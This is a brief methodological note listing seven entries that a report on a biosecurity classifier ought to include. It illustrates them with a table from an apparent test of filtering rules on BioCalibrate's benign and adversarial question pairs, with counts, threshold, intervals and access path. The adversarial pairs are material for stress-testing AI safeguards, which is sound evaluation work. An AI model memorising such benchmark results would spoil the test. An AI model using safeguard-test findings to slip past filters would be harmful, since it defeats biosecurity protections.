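A report on a biosecurity classifier needs at least the seven entries below. The example is Mahato's test of the rules on the BioCalibrate pairs.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy behind the labels | BioCalibrate's released labels, which no independent experts have confirmed |
| Origin of the items | Mostly model-written variants of 30 handwritten seeds; no complete record of which pair came from which seed |
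| Counts, including missing results | Interventions on 31 of 104 benign and 95 of 104 adversarial questions; no answers missing |
| Threshold rule | 0.60, chosen earlier on separate LAB-Bench questions |
| Intervals | At most 40.9% of benign questions and a J of at least 51.0 points, with no adjustment for shared seeds |
| Date | August 2026 |
| Access path | Claude Opus 4.5 through Google's Vertex AI; the provider's refusals came first, then the rules |
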